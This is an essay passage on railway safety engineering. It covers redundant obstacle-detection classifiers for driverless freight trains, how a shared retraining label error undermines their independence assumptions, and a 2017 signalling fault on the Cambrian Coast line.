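Some engineers hope to make up for an imperfect classifier by using several. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, calculated whether this could work for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They treated one dangerous miss in 10 million hours as tolerable.

Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, so does the module. In their example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the module misses:

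0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions such as fog that degrade the images, twice a day. One module would then fail dangerously about once in 7,500 hours, far too often. (The paper gives a figure about half as high, which does not match its own inputs.) With three modules, the train brakes as soon as they disagree, so it hits an undetected obstacle only if all three miss it:

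2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That is about 300 times better than necessary, but the calculation multiplies the probabilities of six misses, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues say the three modules must be trained differently and use different image-processing software.

Now suppose that plastic sheeting keeps blowing onto the line and stopping the trains. The operator collects the clips, labels the sheeting harmless and retrains all three neural networks on them. By mistake, the label also covers clips in which sheeting hides something solid, such as a pile of stolen cable. All three networks learn to ignore both. If such piles make up 1% of obstacles, what happens next depends on the other channels:

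| Design | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As calculated, all six channels independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 300 times better |
| Networks share the error, conventional channels independent | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | About twice as good |
| All channels are networks that share the error | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | About 8,300 times worse |

The second design remains safe because its conventional channels were not trained on the wrong label, but one bad batch of labels has still used up nearly all of its safety margin. The third design matters because Gleirscher and colleagues allow a module to use two differently trained networks instead of a network and a conventional program. The result for the second design may also be optimistic, since Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that conventional programs, too, fail together on hard cases.

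Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to test whether two detection channels are independent. Software identifies the pixels each channel based its decision on, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. The check is sensible, but two channels can use different parts of the image of a grey rock at dusk and both miss it. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be better evidence, though it takes many more pictures of obstacles.

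Their test for blind spots has the same difficulty. It sorts the pictures that a network recognises as obstacles into groups, then draws random pictures of obstacles until every group has appeared. If every picture drawn fits one of the groups, a large blind spot is unlikely. Engineers need about 3,000 independent pictures of obstacles on tracks to have a 95% chance of finding a blind spot that affects one obstacle in 1,000, but existing data sets contain few real ones.

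One alarm is enough to stop the train, which suggests a safer way to update the modules. If the detectors miss a new kind of obstacle, the operator needs to correct only one of the three modules. The other two keep their existing behaviour and evidence. To remove a false alarm, however, the operator has to change every module that raises it, and each of them learns to ignore something. Those updates warrant separate data, separate annotators and the slowest approval.

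Extra modules also cause extra stops. If each of six modules raises a false alarm once every 100 hours, and the alarms are independent, the train stops unnecessarily about once every 17 hours. An operator under pressure to run on time will want to retrain the detectors so that the train stops less often, which is the riskier kind of update.

### Slow approval and the Cambrian line

While a railway waits for approval, it can slow its trains. At 60 km/h, the train in the earlier example stops within 139 metres instead of 556. The lower speed delays each train by two and a half minutes over five kilometres of track. A railway can do this more easily than a road operator, because it controls the whole route and already has a system for imposing temporary speed limits.

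Railway signalling also runs on software. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, the signalling system sends speed limits by radio to a display in the cab. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reported in 2019 that a signalling computer on the line had restarted on the evening of 19 October 2017 and failed to load the temporary speed restrictions, but the signallers' screen showed them as loaded. The next morning, four trains ran without the restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people enough warning of the train.

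Nobody was hurt, and no classifier was involved. But this was a common-cause failure, because one fault affected every train that relied on the data, and the fault did not show on the screen that should have revealed it. Staff discovered the problem after a driver reported a fault on his display. A GoA 4 train has no driver to notice that a familiar speed restriction has disappeared, so it needs an independent check that the restrictions have arrived.

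The railway's caution is also easier to justify because trains provide little evidence after release. If each of Copenhagen's 226 trains met one real obstacle a year, the whole fleet would take about 16 months to meet 300. A first release stage of 11 trains, about 5% of the fleet, would take 27 years. Road operators can learn something from running a few hundred cars for a week, but a railway has to do most of its learning before release.

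This doesn't justify the full delay for every update. A year of assessment is reasonable for a version that teaches the detectors to ignore something, and the railway can accept the false stops in the meantime. A year's delay is much harder to defend when the detectors miss something dangerous and slower running can't remove the risk. In that case, the operator could leave the approved detectors unchanged and add a separate detector for the missed obstacle that can only stop the train. The assessor would still have to check how often it raises false alarms, how much computing time it uses and where it might strand passengers. But most of the evidence about the old detectors would remain valid, as it does when engineers add an independent safety monitor to a car.
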